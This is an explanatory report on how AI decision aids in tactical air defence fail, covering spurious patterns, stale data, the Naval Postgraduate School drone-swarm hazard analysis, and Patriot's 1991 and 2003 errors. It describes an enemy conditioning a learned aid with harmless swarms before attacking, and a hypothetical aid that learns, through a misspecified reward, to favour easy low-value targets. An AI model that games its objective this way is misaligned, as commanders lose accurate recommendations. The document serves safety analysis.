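# How AI decision aids fail in tactical command and control: faulty algorithms, stale data and spurious patterns

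## What tactical decision aids do, and three ways they go wrong

Tactical command and control means directing forces in an ongoing fight, over seconds to days. The term also covers the people, procedures and systems that do the directing. Much of the work consists of working out which objects on a screen are hostile, which of those matter most, and which weapon or unit should deal with each. A decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that does part of this work while a person keeps the formal decision. A battle management aid is a decision aid that recommends which threats to engage, with what and when. In *Battle Management Aids*, a research proposal from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Johnson hopes such aids will shorten timelines, make decisions more confident and improve the use of weapons and sensors.

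Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them from intricate decision trees. In the 1980s the US military deployed Patriot and Aegis, which contained expert systems (software that encodes specialists' rules). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out in *Beyond Targeting* that both air defence systems could go beyond advice and engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators switched that mode on.

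By 2026 such aids are in wide use. The best-known American one, the Maven Smart System, had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in ‘Year of AI,’ Whitworth Says* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that it had reached every US combatant command by March 2026. An October 2026 licence agreement opened it to the whole US Marine Corps. About 5,500 Marines had already used it in one month that summer, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. The American user counts come from the organisations that run or buy the software. They measure accounts and logins, not how often anyone fires on a recommendation.

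### One engagement, step by step

The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a possible target to identifying it, choosing a weapon, engaging and assessing the result. US doctrine names its stages find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides these stages into 28 functions and explains that the process is called a chain because an interruption at any stage can break the whole process. A wrong answer passes to later stages instead, because each stage builds on the previous stage's output.

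In an invented case, a ground battery guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an object 60 kilometres away, at an altitude of 6,000 metres, flying straight towards the airfield at 250 metres per second. The object will arrive in four minutes. It has no fire-control radar (the kind that aims weapons) switched on.

To detect an object, the software separates its echoes from clutter and joins them into a track, a running record of position and speed. If several sensors detect the same aircraft, the software fuses their tracks into one so that the operator does not see duplicates. To identify the aircraft, the software compares its speed, height, route and emissions with stored descriptions of aircraft and labels it, for example, as friendly, hostile or unknown.

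The aid then ranks aircraft by the threat they pose. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of air defence software, describes two criteria for this ranking, capability and intent. Capability is what the aircraft could do, judged from its weapons, its formation and its distance from the defended site. The aid has to infer intent from velocity, heading, altitude, radar emissions, evasive manoeuvres and any resemblance to the enemy's known attack techniques. The review describes capability as fairly straightforward to assess and intent as often very subjective. It also assumes that the ranking software receives only tracks that an earlier stage has labelled hostile or unknown, and treats all of them as threats. The software would therefore rank an airliner mislabelled as hostile or unknown, and omit a bomber mislabelled as friendly.

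The aid then assigns weapons. It can go down the list and give each threat the best weapon still free, or it can work out all the pairings at once to get the best overall result, for example the fewest surviving threats. The second method can give a better result, but the computation becomes very hard with more weapons and threats. At the engage stage, some aids send the order. Maven, for example, passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. At the assess stage, the software compares sensor data from before and after the shot and reports whether the object is still flying. If it is, the cycle starts again.

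The battery commander still makes the decision, but only after the software has labelled and ranked the contact and recommended a missile, by which time part of the four minutes has gone. The central complaint of *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, is that the software structures the decision before the human is involved.

### Rules written by hand and rules learned from data

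Engineers can put knowledge into an aid in two ways. *Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), a Pentagon guide for non-specialists, calls them handcrafted knowledge and machine learning. In a handcrafted system, programmers and experts write a long list of rules of the form "if given this input, produce that output". One rule for the battery might label an aircraft suspect if it is within 80 kilometres, is closing, and sends no identification signal. Anyone who can read the code can find that rule. Tax software, autopilots and missile guidance also use handcrafted rules.

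In machine learning, a model gets its rule from training data instead of having a person write it. The most common form of training data is a large set of examples labelled with the right answer, such as thousands of recorded radar tracks marked "airliner", "strike aircraft" or "drone". An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The finished model then labels new tracks using whatever separated the labels in the examples, which may not be what an air defence officer would have looked for. Allen recommends machine learning where experts cannot turn their intuition into fixed rules, with a condition that matters a great deal in war: the training data has to match the real operational data very closely.

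The choice affects how easily anyone can find an error. An engineer can find a mistake in a handwritten rule by reading it, but usually has to infer a large network's mistake from how the model behaves. When Johnson and colleagues scored eight learning methods against their 28 kill chain functions, only four simple statistical methods made the final map, partly because a user can see how they reach an answer. Neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, were left out. The scores were the team's own judgments, not results of trials. Not all fielded systems follow that advice. Maven's image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware, uses computer vision algorithms trained on millions of labelled pictures.

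### Three failures, and the repair that tells them apart

Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a hazard analysis from the Naval Postgraduate School, that an aid's training data could be "faulty, old, or meaningless". The algorithm can also be at fault, even when the data is good. These errors look alike on the screen because each produces a wrong label or a wrong rank, but they need different repairs, as the invented contact can show.

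A faulty base algorithm gives wrong answers even on correct, current data. (The base algorithm is the set of rules, calculations or objectives the aid uses to produce its output, whatever data it receives.) Suppose the battery's aid ranks threats by distance alone. It ranks a slow drone, 30 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres per second, above the contact because the drone is closer. But the drone needs ten minutes to arrive and the contact needs only four. Every figure in the system is accurate, so a better radar or fresher intelligence would not change the ranking. The fix is to rewrite the rule so that it uses time to arrival.

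Learned systems also have a base algorithm, which is the objective their developers set for training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical aid whose developers inadvertently reward it for the wrong thing, so it learns to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm over high-value ones. Training it on more data of the same kind would only reinforce that preference.

A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its data is stale. Suppose an engineer has fixed the ranking rule, and the aid now combines time to arrival with how well a contact's behaviour fits the enemy's known methods of attack. An entry in its library, correct last year, describes enemy strike aircraft as coming in below 500 metres and switching on their fire-control radar. The enemy has since begun to release glide bombs from 6,000 metres with the radar off. A contact attacking this way fits the stored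 profile badly, so the aid puts it at the bottom of the list. Someone has to replace the entry, but the code doesn't need to change.

A spurious pattern, or shortcut, is a regularity in the training data that predicts the label there but has no stable link to what the label means. Suppose a learned model identifies aircraft, and nearly all the hostile tracks in its training data came from a coastal radar that updates every four seconds, while nearly all the airliner tracks came from an inland radar that updates every ten. The model can get almost every label right from the update interval alone. When the inland radar picks up the contact, the model labels it an airliner. Another year of recordings from the same two radars would not help, because they would contain the same coincidence. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem if its tracks came from the same collection. Fixing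 the problem requires training and testing on recordings that break the link between radar and label, with airliners seen from the coast and hostile aircraft seen from inland, but it does not require changing the training algorithm.

The boundaries between these failures are not always clear. A handwritten rule may contain a fixed number, such as the top speed of an enemy missile, that was right when a programmer entered it ten years ago but is now wrong. The number looks like part of the algorithm, but by the repair test it is stale data, because replacing it fixes the problem. Data can also be wrong from the start, because somebody mislabelled it or an enemy planted it, and checking its date would not reveal the error. The basic distinction between method and data still holds. Roux and van Vuuren observe that good algorithms for combining sensor data cannot compensate for poor data, and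 they cite a warning that a badly chosen method of combining it can make a system perform worse than its worst single sensor.

Stale data comes in two forms, and one is much harder to fix. A stale record is a single entry in a database or library, and a clerk can correct it in minutes once someone notices the error. Stale training data has shaped parameters throughout the model, so a team must gather and label new examples, retrain the model and test it again. A record can also carry the date of its last review, but a model's output doesn't show which old examples influenced it.

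It also matters whether the data describes enemy forces or enemy tactics. Data on forces covers what they are and where they are, such as the appearance of a certain tank or the grid reference of a missile battery. Data on tactics covers how the enemy behaves, such as the height at which he attacks, the routes he takes and what he does just before firing. A single satellite picture can show that a battery has moved, but analysts need several engagements to work out that the enemy has changed his method of attack, and the first of those may go badly. Tactics are also harder to predict because they involve human interactions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking, from predictions that rest on physical laws.

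Distribution shift is the machine learning term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. CSET, which calls the problem "context shifts", warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A shift can expose stale training data, because the enemy has changed, or a spurious pattern, because the coincidence behind it no longer holds, so noticing the shift is not enough to determine which repair to make.

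### Missed threats and false alarms

Whatever the cause, an identification error takes one of two forms. The aid can miss a threat, by treating something hostile as harmless or ranking it too low to act on, or it can raise a false alarm by treating something harmless as hostile. If operators lower the amount of evidence the aid needs before it labels a contact hostile, it will miss fewer attackers but raise more false alarms.

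When real threats are rare, even a good aid can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 1,000 contacts cross the battery's screen and 10 are hostile. An aid that catches nine in ten of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 2% of the others will raise 9 true alarms and about 20 false ones. It classifies about 98% of all contacts correctly, but roughly two in three of its alarms are false.

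A missed threat mainly harms the defenders, who may lose soldiers, aircraft or ships. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the contact was. The defenders may shoot down a friendly aircraft or kill the civilians aboard an airliner. Firing at a decoy or a flock of birds wastes a missile that the battery may need to stop the next real attacker. Shooting down an aircraft from a country that was not yet in the fight may widen the war.

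In the best-known naval false alarm, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Airbus A300 airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Johnson and colleagues present it as a case of time-critical decision-making under stress, and they point to human error and cognitive limits in such decisions rather than to a software fault. A false alarm is therefore not always evidence of a bad algorithm or bad data.

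Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Cruz and colleagues open their analysis with a fictional night watch on a destroyer, where a screen shows a warning of an inbound missile and identifies its target as the aircraft carrier, with "95%" beside the name. If the aid is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 such messages identify the right ship. If only 60 do, the officer cannot tell that from the screen.

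Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A commander who has four minutes and one contact labelled "airliner" has a reason to turn their attention elsewhere, whether the label came from a sound model or from one that relied on the radar's update interval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect people to check least when events are moving fast and a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation.

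## A destroyer and a drone swarm: the Naval Postgraduate School's hazard analysis

The warning about "faulty, old, or meaningless" data comes from a project by Cruz and colleagues, five master's students in systems engineering. All five already worked for the US military, two at the Missile Defense Agency, two for the Army and one as a Marine Corps pilot. Their September 2021 report was one of five strands in a larger study for the Naval Air Warfare Center. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) summarise the larger study in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* and warn that the root causes of such failures may be hard to detect, predict and prevent.

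Air and missile defence did not yet use machine learning, so the students had no working aid to examine. They carried out a hazard analysis instead, which works back from a hypothetical accident to its possible causes. They divided an engagement into four functions (sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill) and wrote three scenarios. For each scenario they drew a fault tree, with the accident at the top, the hazards that could lead to it underneath, and the individual failures at the bottom. They rated each failure's likelihood and impact on five-step scales and combined the two ratings into a low, moderate or high risk.

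The first scenario is about trust. A ballistic missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States, and the aid's recommendation conflicts with the crew's standing plan. The team rates this scenario moderate overall, and the worst failure is that the crew takes too long to decide. The team rates the other two scenarios high, and both involve mistakes by the aids.

### Harmless swarms, then a hostile one

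In the second scenario, a destroyer with the Aegis air defence system patrols contested waters. Its AI decision aid was trained during development on examples of many tactical threats. It has since observed several drone swarms, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the aid relies on its earlier data and does not identify a threat or recommend engaging. The drones then attack the ship.

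Cruz and colleagues also describe a version in which the enemy causes this deliberately. The enemy sends small surveillance swarms until the aid classes them as harmless, then sends armed drones in a swarm of similar size and characteristics. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Johnson (2021), the project's adviser, warns that hackers could poison a military decision aid with corrupt data, both during development and in service. But the enemy in this scenario doesn't need to hack anything, and a check for corrupt data would find nothing because every record of an earlier swarm is true.

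In their conclusions, the students connect the scenario with concept drift, a distribution shift in which the same observation comes to mean something different. Here, a small swarm that used to mean surveillance comes to mean an attack. Concept drift describes the moment of the attack well, but the aid was already vulnerable because its data contained only harmless swarms, so it had no way to learn what distinguishes a hostile one. "Drone swarms are harmless" was a spurious pattern that held for every swarm in the data. The fix is to add real or simulated hostile swarms to the data.

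The tree also covers the reverse mishap, in which the aid mistakes a harmless swarm for a threat and the destroyer attacks it. The students doubt that this is a safety problem in itself, but they worry that it may provoke further enemy attacks, which could kill people and destroy equipment.

### The failure tree and its ratings

Two hazards can lead to a successful attack on the ship. The aid may misidentify the swarm, or it may identify the swarm correctly and respond badly. Under each hazard, the students separate failures of training from failures of the learning system in use, and they list nine failures in all.

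| Hazard | Failure | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification (training) | Faulty base algorithms | Medium low | Critical | Moderate |
| Misidentification (training) | Outdated data on enemy tactics | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Misidentification (training) | Training data leaks to the enemy | Low | Critical | Moderate |
| Misidentification (learning system) | Meaningless patterns | Medium high | Critical | High |
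| Misidentification (learning system) | Training data lost or overwritten | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Misidentification (learning system) | Wrong priority between new data and training data | Medium low | Serious | Moderate |
| Ineffective response (training) | Outdated data on enemy forces | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Ineffective response (learning system) | Response comes too late | Medium high | Serious | High |
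| Ineffective response (learning system) | Ineffective engagement recommended | High | Critical | High |

The students list the two kinds of outdated data under different hazards. Old data on tactics leads the aid to mislabel the swarm, while old data on forces leads it to misjudge what the enemy's weapons can do, so it may recommend the wrong response to a correctly labelled swarm. They give both a medium likelihood because someone has to set up an update process and then keep updating the system in the field.

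They consider faulty base algorithms less likely because the Navy would have to field the aid with correct, current algorithms. They rate meaningless patterns as more likely because the aid in the scenario lacked the right data for an informed decision. They give nearly the same reason for their rating of the ineffective engagement, the only one of the nine failures at the top of both scales.

None of the nine is simply a lack of examples. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), a talk that draws on the students' work, lists among other root causes data sets that leave out unusual situations. That cause fits the destroyer's aid better than any in the tree. An engineer who worked through the tree could check the algorithms, the dates and the backups without asking whether the aid's data included a hostile swarm.

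### How a hundred harmless swarms change the recommendation

The students do not quantify this habituation, but a simple model can. Suppose an aid uses only its record of past swarms to estimate the chance that the next one is hostile. Let p be the long-run share of swarms that are hostile. The aid starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If the true share is p, the chance of seeing n harmless swarms in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Each harmless swarm therefore takes weight away from the high values of p. The aid's estimate is the average of p under the new weights:

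P(next swarm is hostile) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

This is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. The result is the same as if the aid had started with one hostile and one harmless swarm on record.

The aid also needs a rule for when to recommend firing. Suppose a missed attack carries a loss of 1,000 units and a needless engagement a loss of 10, and that firing at a hostile swarm always works and carries no loss. If the probability that the swarm is hostile is q, the average loss is 1,000q for holding fire and 10(1 − q) for firing. Firing has the lower average loss when q is above 10/1,010, or about 0.99%.

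| Harmless swarms so far | Estimated chance that the next is hostile | Expected cost of holding fire | Expected cost of firing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 5 | Fire |
| 8 | 10% | 100 | 9 | Fire |
| 48 | 2% | 20 | 9.8 | Fire |
| 98 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | Fire |
| 100 | 0.98% | 9.80 | 9.90 | Hold |

After 99 harmless swarms the two costs are equal, and after 100 the aid stops recommending fire. To build up this record, the crew must have correctly turned down 99 recommendations to fire, so they have little reason to question the aid when its advice finally matches their own judgment.

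The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each swarm is a random draw with the same fixed p. That might be reasonable for flocks of birds. An enemy, though, chooses which swarms the ship sees and can take the aid into account when choosing.

He might have either of two plans. Under the first, he only watches the ship. Under the second, he sends harmless swarms until the aid stops recommending fire, and then attacks. Either plan would certainly produce 100 harmless swarms, so seeing them is no evidence for one plan over the other. If the crew gave the second plan a 5% chance before the first swarm appeared, they should still give it 5% now. Under that plan, the next swarm is the attack. Holding fire therefore has an expected loss of 50 and firing has an expected loss of 9.5, so the same record and the same losses for each outcome now favour firing.

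The answer depends heavily on the 5%, which is invented, and also on timing. If the attack could come at any point in the next thousand swarms, the chance that it is the next one is much smaller. But an enemy who can guess the aid's threshold has a good reason to strike soon after the aid crosses it. Deception planners call this technique conditioning, or "cry wolf", and used it on human observers long before machine learning existed.

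Setting a minimum for the aid's estimate of hostility wouldn't solve the problem. If the estimate could never fall below 1%, the aid would recommend firing on every swarm for as long as the ship was at sea. The aid needs evidence about the current swarm. Suppose the drones do something that attackers are ten times as likely to do as observers. After 100 harmless swarms, the odds of hostility are 1 to 101. This evidence raises them to 10 to 101, a chance of about 9%, which is far above the firing threshold. The long harmless record therefore matters most when the new swarm looks like the old ones, as the enemy ensures it does in the deliberate version of the scenario.

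### Two aids that disagree about an airfield

The third scenario is set on land, at an airfield defended by Patriot batteries. THAAD, a missile defence system with wider coverage, protects the base and a nearby city. A Marine Corps radar monitors the air, and US fighters defend the airspace. Hostile bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the local sensors, but early warning radars elsewhere detect the threats. A strategic aid, which coordinates the overall defence, relays the warning and assigns the bombers to the airfield's tactical aid. The tactical aid rejects the assignment and responds to the cruise missiles instead. The accident being analysed is a successful enemy attack on the base.

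Cruz and colleagues do not settle which aid was right. Attacking the bombers might prevent further launches, while the missiles already in flight are the more immediate danger. The students are mainly concerned that the two aids have no way to resolve the disagreement. They identify seven failures and rate four of them high:

- The strategic aid cannot process the tactical aid's disagreement (high likelihood, serious impact).
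- The two levels have no adequate procedure for handling disagreement (medium high, critical).
- The strategic aid recommends an ineffective assignment of forces (high, critical).
- The tactical level chooses ineffective forces to meet the threat (high, critical).

The other three, rated moderate, are a late update to the strategic recommendation, mistrust of that recommendation, and a tactical response that nobody reports back to the strategic aid.

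The ratings for force assignment are poorly supported. The students justify the high likelihood of a bad assignment with the same reason they gave for the first failure on the list, that nobody had programmed the system to understand disagreement from other systems. That explains why a dispute would go unresolved, but not why the assignment itself would be bad. An aid working alone could still send the wrong interceptors if its method of weapon-target assignment (allotting limited weapons to several threats) was wrong. As a remedy, the students want developers to program the aids to share information and set priorities together, but two aids can also agree on a poor assignment.

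### Monthly updates and "proper programming"

For the destroyer, the students recommend updating the algorithms and the data on enemy tactics and forces at least monthly, and sooner if new information arrives. Encryption, firewalls and vetting would protect the training data from theft, and backups would guard against its loss. Response deadlines, adjusted as the threat gets closer, would deal with late recommendations. For meaningless patterns and ineffective engagements, they mainly recommend proper programming and updates, along with studies of how friendly forces behave. For the airfield, they propose joint requirements across the armed services, compatibility tests and real-time communication between aids. They also want continuous monitoring after deployment and a Pentagon directive on how to verify and validate systems that use machine learning.

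Monthly updates are a suitable remedy for stale data. They are much more frequent than the annual revision that the students accept for the crew's own operating plan, although the students don't explain why a month is the right interval. But monthly updates could make habituation worse. If each one adds more harmless swarms from the ship's own records, the estimate of hostility falls further. To prevent this, the updates have to include hostile swarms, and the ship can't record one until somebody attacks it. Johnson notes that when military data doesn't exist, developers have to simulate it or collect it in fleet exercises and war games, and that this is costly.

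The most common remedy in the study is "programming", which an appendix lists for 18 failures, including faulty base algorithms, mistrust of a recommendation and meaningless patterns. Programming suits a faulty algorithm. But machine learning, in a definition the students quote, teaches computers to act "without being explicitly programmed", and programming does not fix a meaningless pattern that comes from the recordings rather than the code.

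Their proposal to study friendly behaviour is more promising, because the study could supply harmless examples that vary in size, route and timing. That variety would make it harder for the model to rely on any one of those features, but the model would still have no hostile examples to compare them with.

### How much the ratings can bear

Cruz and colleagues call the risks "unquantifiable" because the systems were hypothetical, and say they based the ratings on their experience and tactical knowledge. They recommend a quantitative analysis once such aids exist. The ratings are therefore the judgement of five informed people, and the difference between "moderate" and "high" should carry little weight.

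The students rate faulty algorithms and lost data as unlikely because they assume the Navy will take proper precautions, but they rate meaningless patterns as likely on the assumption that those precautions have already failed, since the aid in the scenario had the wrong data. They acknowledge that meaningless patterns would have scored lower if they had assumed proper precautions throughout. The comparison therefore cannot show that meaningless patterns are more dangerous than faulty algorithms.

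The impact scores have a similar problem. The students cite danger to "life/assets" both for rating the impact of a faulty algorithm critical and for rating the impact of outdated data serious, one step lower. In a separate list of hazards common to all computer systems, they rate corrupt or incorrect data a high risk with a critical impact, and they justify its likelihood by saying that data goes out of date without regular updates. In the destroyer scenario, they rate outdated data only a moderate risk.

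The overall scores do not follow from the individual ones either. The students say they averaged the risks in each scenario. The destroyer's nine failures are three high risks, five moderate and one low. If high counts as 3, moderate as 2 and low as 1, the average is 2.2, which is closer to moderate than to the high rating the scenario received. For the airfield, the students rate the probability of conflicting advice as low in the final chapter and then, a few paragraphs later, as medium high.

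Each failure also has a single rating, whichever mishap it causes. A meaningless pattern can lead the aid to ignore an attack or to fire on harmless drones, and these errors may do very different amounts of harm. In the habituation example, the ratio of those harms determined when the aid should fire.

Simulation could replace some of this judgement with measurement, even before anyone builds a complete aid. Johnson reports simulations by Edwards, another student at the school, of a ship defending itself against drone swarms with a laser. The ship won 106 of 161 runs (66%) when it shot at the closest drone first, and 100 of 112 (89%) when it shot at the armed drones first. The difference measures the effect of one kind of ineffective engagement, a poor choice of which drone to shoot first. The better rule works only if the ship can identify the armed drones, and the aid on the students' destroyer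 could not identify any of the drones as a threat.

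## Air defence software that misread what it tracked: Patriot in 1991 and 2003, and a US cruiser in 2024

Cruz and colleagues had to guess how likely a faulty base algorithm was, because nobody had yet built the aid they were analysing. Investigators of older air defence software have had real accidents to study, the clearest of which involve the US Army's Patriot. In 1991 and 2003 Patriot ran on handcrafted rules, not machine learning, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists both 2003 shootdowns in which it killed allied aircrew. The database's press reports on them include The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

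### Dhahran, 1991: one tenth of a second in 24 bits

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries protecting the area's airfields and seaports, was assigned to the air base and did not engage the missile. The fullest account of why is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for the US Congress. GAO staff examined the relevant machine instructions themselves, so the diagnosis does not depend on the Army's word alone.

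Patriot's radar starts by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be next and calculates a range gate, a limited region of airspace around that point. The software then processes only echoes from inside the gate. If the object appears there, the software confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software filters out the echo of a real missile.

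The software needs the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection to place the gate. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after one hour it stood at 36,000. The computer converted that count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, with 0011 repeating forever. Patriot's registers, the small stores in which a processor does its arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the number off. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that the resulting errors were proportional to the time on the clock.

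GAO does not print the shortened number, but its error figures match a value with 23 binary places, which would leave one bit for the sign:

- Stored value of one tenth: 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.09999990463
- Error per tick: 0.1 − 0.09999990463 ≈ 0.00000009537 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate moves away from the missile as the hours add up:

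| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Patriot would have failed to track the Scud at either speed. Army officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted five times as far as the system could tolerate.

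GAO's explanation leaves out a step. A prediction depends on the time between two moments, and if the software had shortened both times equally, subtracting one from the other would have cancelled nearly all of the error. Over an interval of one second, about a millionth of a second would have remained. The full error of a third of a second could affect the prediction only if the software combined a shortened time with a more exact one. This suggests that the conversion was inconsistent as well as imprecise, and an engineer checking each line separately could miss that.

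The clock error was tolerable in the role Patriot was designed for. Its engineers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. After four hours, the error would displace the gate for such a target by about 9 metres. In Saudi Arabia, the targets flew more than twice as fast and the batteries stayed in place. A correct conversion would have worked in both settings, and the Army eventually fixed the calculation, so Dhahran is better described as a case of a faulty algorithm than of misuse.

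### Fifteen days from the first sign to the fix

The Army had little data on how Patriot was performing. The system had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against attaching portable ones because they feared these might shut it down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours.

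The shift grows in proportion to running time, so 20% after eight hours means 50% after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the Israeli data to work out that limit. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a stretch. They corrected the calculation and released the new software on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't specify how long was too long.

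Alpha Battery must have begun its final run by the day of that warning. Switching the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Any restart in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the shift below the limit, so including one number in the message might have been enough to keep the battery able to fire. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

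*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses Dhahran to illustrate how flaws in software development and acquisition contribute to military accidents. GAO's chronology supports that reading, since the programmers had found and fixed the bug nine days before the attack and the later failures were in delivering the fix and advising users.

The useful data was about Patriot itself, because it exposed the error to the people who could correct it. The Army learned more about how Scuds fly with every launch, but more current data on the enemy would not have helped, because even a perfect figure for a Scud's speed would have gone into a calculation that used the wrong time.

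The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but a shot might not have stopped the missile anyway. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that the Scuds fired in 1991 broke up in flight, which made them harder to hit.

### Kuwait, 2003: a descending jet that met the criteria for a missile

Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success. Its summary also covers three friendly-fire incidents, and in two of them Patriot batteries shot down coalition aircraft.

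Early on 23 March, Kuwaiti time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just started its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

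The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, appeared on their screen. It was coming straight towards them, and if the label was right, their own radar was the target. They challenged the contact with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a signal with a code. They got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so the wrong label put the Tornado in danger.

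Patriot's software assigns such a label by comparing a contact's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, with programmed criteria. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among these characteristics. The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them.

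The British summary does not give the thresholds, but two invented missiles can show the problem. Missile A flies at 600 to 900 metres per second and dives at 30 to 60 degrees. Missile B flies at 250 to 400 metres per second and descends at 2 to 10 degrees. A rule broad enough to match both will also match a jet descending at 3 degrees and 260 metres per second. If the enemy has only missile A, the rule can be written for A alone, which will exclude the jet.

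With a narrower rule, the battery will fail to recognise an incoming missile B if the enemy has secretly bought some. Programmers who don't know where a battery will be deployed therefore have a good reason to write broad criteria, but somebody then has to narrow them for the actual war. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, "based on the known threat from Iraq".

More or newer intelligence about Iraq would have made no difference until someone used it to rewrite the rule. As the word "known" indicates, the coalition already had the relevant intelligence, but the rule took no account of it. The criteria weren't stale either, since the missiles they described existed.

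### What a missing IFF reply is worth

IFF Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being labelled a missile and engaged.

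How strongly a missing IFF reply points to an enemy depends on how rare real threats are, as with the alarms of the invented airfield battery. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, against nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and gives the ratio as 4,000 to 1. Suppose that IFF fails on one friendly flight in 100 and that a missile never replies. For every 4,000 friendly flights, there will be 40 silent aircraft and one silent missile. A silent contact is then still 40 times as likely to be a friend as a missile, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the flight profile, which is weak evidence if it also fits a jet coming in to land.

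The 1% figure is invented. The Defense Science Board gives no failure rate in its summary, but it says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already shown this. The ratio also counts only ballistic missiles. The summary reports no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, so that label may have been even less likely to be correct.

Patriot's errors were rare relative to the number of flights, with two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But two of the 11 targets that the Defense Science Board describes Patriot batteries firing at were friendly.

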